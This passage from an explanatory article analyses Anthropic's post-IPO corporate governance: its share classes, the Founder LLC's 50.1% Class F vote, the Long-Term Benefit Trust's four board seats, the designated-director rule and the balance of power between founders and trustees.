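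By a rough estimate, the people who bought shares in the offering have about 5% of the general vote. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, which implies some 17 billion shares in total. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, all of it non-voting Class N. Subtracting their shares and the fund's leaves about 11 billion, and the estimate assumes that nearly all of these are Class A. The buyers would have about 20% of the general vote if they and the founders were the only Class A holders, but employees and earlier investors also own Class A stock.

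Some companies protect minority holders with cumulative voting, which lets stockholders put all their votes for several seats on one candidate. With three seats open, holders of 49.9% of the votes could guarantee themselves one. Delaware allows cumulative voting only if a company's charter provides for it. Anthropic rules out such protection in its filing, warning Class A holders that they generally cannot affect a vote or the election of directors "regardless of how they vote."

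Founder control of this kind is common at technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Usually, founders own shares with several votes each, so they lose power as they sell or give shares away. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about 48 million Class A shares, but the Class F share would still have 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in how the LLC votes.

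### How the Founder LLC decides

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the LLC's seven initial members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic also calls a co-founder, has no part in the LLC's decisions.

A majority of the members decides how to vote the share. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven can therefore control most of the general vote. The Amodei siblings are two of the seven, so they need the support of at least two others to keep their places on the board, and the other five could elect someone else, unless an agreement among the founders protects the siblings' seats.

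If the founders fail to reach a majority, for instance because three favor a candidate, three oppose the candidate and one abstains, the Class F votes follow the split among the Class A votes. In the 1,000-vote example, if 70% of the Class A votes went to a rival candidate, about 351 of the 501 Class F votes would too, and the rival would win 700–300. A deadlock among the founders is therefore the only situation in which the other stockholders can decide an election while Class F exists. Even then, the founders may have considerable influence. Their own Class A shares make up about 15% of the class on the rough estimate above, and would affect the split if Anthropic counts them.

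The Class F share ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the LLC. If exactly three were left, two of them could decide how it votes. Dina reported that the founders can also name successors in a ranked, confidential list. If successors count toward the minimum of three, Class F could last well beyond the founders' careers, and stockholders would not know in advance who would control it.

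### Staggered terms after Class F

Once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size. Members will serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the October filing, compares this to the US Senate. With seven seats, the groups would presumably have three, two and two members.

Staggered terms make a takeover slower. Without the Class F share, someone who bought most of the Class A stock could elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. If each of those three was in a different group, the buyer would need three annual elections to replace them all. Removing them early would be hard because, under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors with staggered terms only for cause. Even if the buyer won all three seats, the board would still have four directors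 chosen by the Trust.

Large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered terms in this century and now put every director up for election each year, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders on issues such as executive pay. Anthropic's founders don't need staggered terms to protect them while they hold 50.1% of the vote. The terms' later start date suggests that Anthropic intended them to partly replace the founders' votes.

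### What happened to the investors' seat

Since 2023, holders of preferred stock had elected one director, almost certainly Razavi. The new structure has five classes of stock (A, E, F, N and T), all common, so no preferred holders remain to elect a director. Preferred shares normally convert into common shares when a company goes public. At Anthropic, investors with voting preferred stock would have received Class A shares and joined everyone else in the 49.9%.

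The general vote fills one more seat than the common stockholders did, and the number of Trust seats did not change, so the extra seat must be the one that investors used to fill. Investors thus lost the right to a director of their own, and the founders gained control over a third seat.

Razavi was still a director when Anthropic filed for the offering. An October 27 TechCrunch article, summarized by the Chinese news site ifeng, listed her among the six sitting directors, with one seat vacant. No announcement of her departure is known, so she very probably stayed on through the closing.

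It is less clear whose vote now supports her place on the board. Most likely nobody elected her again and she continued under the preferred holders' earlier vote, though Anthropic's stockholders might have re-elected her as part of the preparations for the offering. Either way, her next election depends on the Founder LLC, and Spark Capital and the other investors cannot keep her on the board if a majority of the founders prefers somebody else.

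She used to be the only director whom neither the founders nor the Trust could remove without cause. In the tied votes that were possible after May 2026, she could side with either group without risking her seat. If she wants another term, she now has a reason to stay on good terms with the founders.

### The chair, the committees and the designated director

Daniela Amodei chairs the board. Hastings is the lead independent director, a post that companies often create when the chair is also an executive. The lead independent director typically runs outside directors' meetings held without management. According to KSL, Liddell and Narasimhan were the members of the board's safety and risk committee as of late October. If the Trust chose Liddell, its directors hold every seat on the committee closest to the Trust's purpose.

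Daniela Amodei, a founder, also sits on the nominating and corporate governance committee, although as Anthropic's president she is not independent. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one person or group has more than half of the votes for directors. KSL attributes Anthropic's status as a controlled company to the Trust's power over the board.

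Her place there matters because of an unusual rule about one of the Trust's four seats, whose holder ifeng's summary calls the "designated" director. When the Trust nominates someone for that seat, or tries to remove the holder without cause, the nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision. If it refuses, Anthropic's employees vote on the decision. Zinner also mentions an additional approval requirement for one of the Trust's seats, so the rule apparently remained in the final prospectus.

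The employees probably vote through the Class E stock, which Anthropic issues to its staff but not to the co-founders. It has no economic value and carries votes only on certain limited matters. The cover of the October filing suggests the exception by stating that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors.

The rule leaves the Trust free to choose three directors, the same number that the founders control. On a full board, the designated director can break a tie between the two groups. If that director starts to vote with the founders, the trustees need either the committee or the employees to agree to a replacement without cause, whereas they can remove any of their other three directors at will.

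The committee can't act on Daniela Amodei's wishes alone if other members disagree with her. If most of its members are trust-elected directors, they have little reason to refuse the Trust's choice, and the employees might never have to vote. But the board normally decides who sits on its committees, so a board majority friendly to the founders could change the committee's membership before the trustees make their choice.

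The nominating committee has a smaller role in choosing trustees. The trustees still elect new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit, but they must notify the committee in advance. The founders will therefore usually know beforehand who is joining the Trust and have a chance to object, but they cannot veto the choice.

### How stockholders could change the Trust's power

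Before the offering, very large majorities of stockholders could probably change the Trust's special rights without its consent, under the charter thresholds that *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* set out or, from September 2026, under the unpublished trust agreement. After the offering, any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties, according to Stokel-Walker. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Neither gives the percentages required, and Mowshowitz may have been thinking partly of the designated seat. The old thresholds cannot have survived unchanged, because some of them required separate votes of preferred stock. The founders' 50.1% is probably not enough by itself, because under Delaware law a charter amendment that takes away a class's special rights generally also needs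 that class's approval, and the Trust owns the only Class T share. The trust agreement could still oblige the Trust to accept a change that enough stockholders and employees supported.

### Whether the founders or the Trust hold the stronger position

Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders "will largely run Anthropic indefinitely." There are good reasons to agree. The founders can fill three board seats, and two of them are the chief executive and the chair. They also run the company day to day, while the filing, as Popular AI notes, explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

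This makes some descriptions of the Trust too strong. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. That is right if it means that the Trust's directors could outvote the others when they hold four seats and agree, but the trustees themselves have no general veto over what Anthropic does.

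Management also has the first say in many decisions that never reach a board vote, such as whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. A board majority could presumably insist on deciding, but the directors would have to know about the release in time and be willing to confront the chief executive.

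The case for the Trust starts with the fact that the Class F share has no votes in the election of the Trust's directors, and no amount of Class A stock would change that. Popular AI warns against adding the two powers together as if they were percentages of the same vote. Four directors who agree can outvote the founders' three on anything a simple majority decides, including who runs the company. The Class T share also has no expiry date, while Class F ends when too few founders are left.

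Frazier's main worry about the Trust was the trustees. He called the choice of five people for such consequential work "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and noted that the founders had been involved in choosing the first ones. He thought that involvement could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. The concern about independence has weakened, because Neil Buddy Shah is the only original trustee still serving. However, the founders can still make their preferences known, because a committee that includes Daniela Amodei receives advance notice.

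The Trust's majority looks secure against outside shareholders. Amazon and Google have no votes in these elections, public shareholders have too few, and a hostile buyer could not gain control of the Trust's seats by buying Class A stock. Anthropic also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission might acquire the Class T share. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions in that case.

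The Trust's position is weaker against the founders and employees acting together. If the trustees wanted to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive, they could count on at most three directors whom they can choose and remove freely, and would also need the designated director. If that director refused, the trustees would have to persuade the nominating committee or win an employee vote against the founders. At OpenAI in 2023, an employee revolt helped bring Sam Altman back. Anthropic's staff might judge differently, since many joined because of its mission, but they also own stock and work for the executives whose future would be at stake.

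The founders therefore hold the stronger position for now, but it is less secure than one would expect from the 50.1% figure. They cannot choose the Trust's four directors, who could outvote them at any meeting if the board were full and all four agreed. While Kreps's old seat stays empty, the founders can win most disputed votes with only Razavi's support, if the new charter kept the chief executive's tie-breaking vote.

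Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic if enough founders leave. The Trust would still elect four directors, while the power to elect the other three would pass to the Class A holders, whose votes could be spread among a very large number of people and funds.
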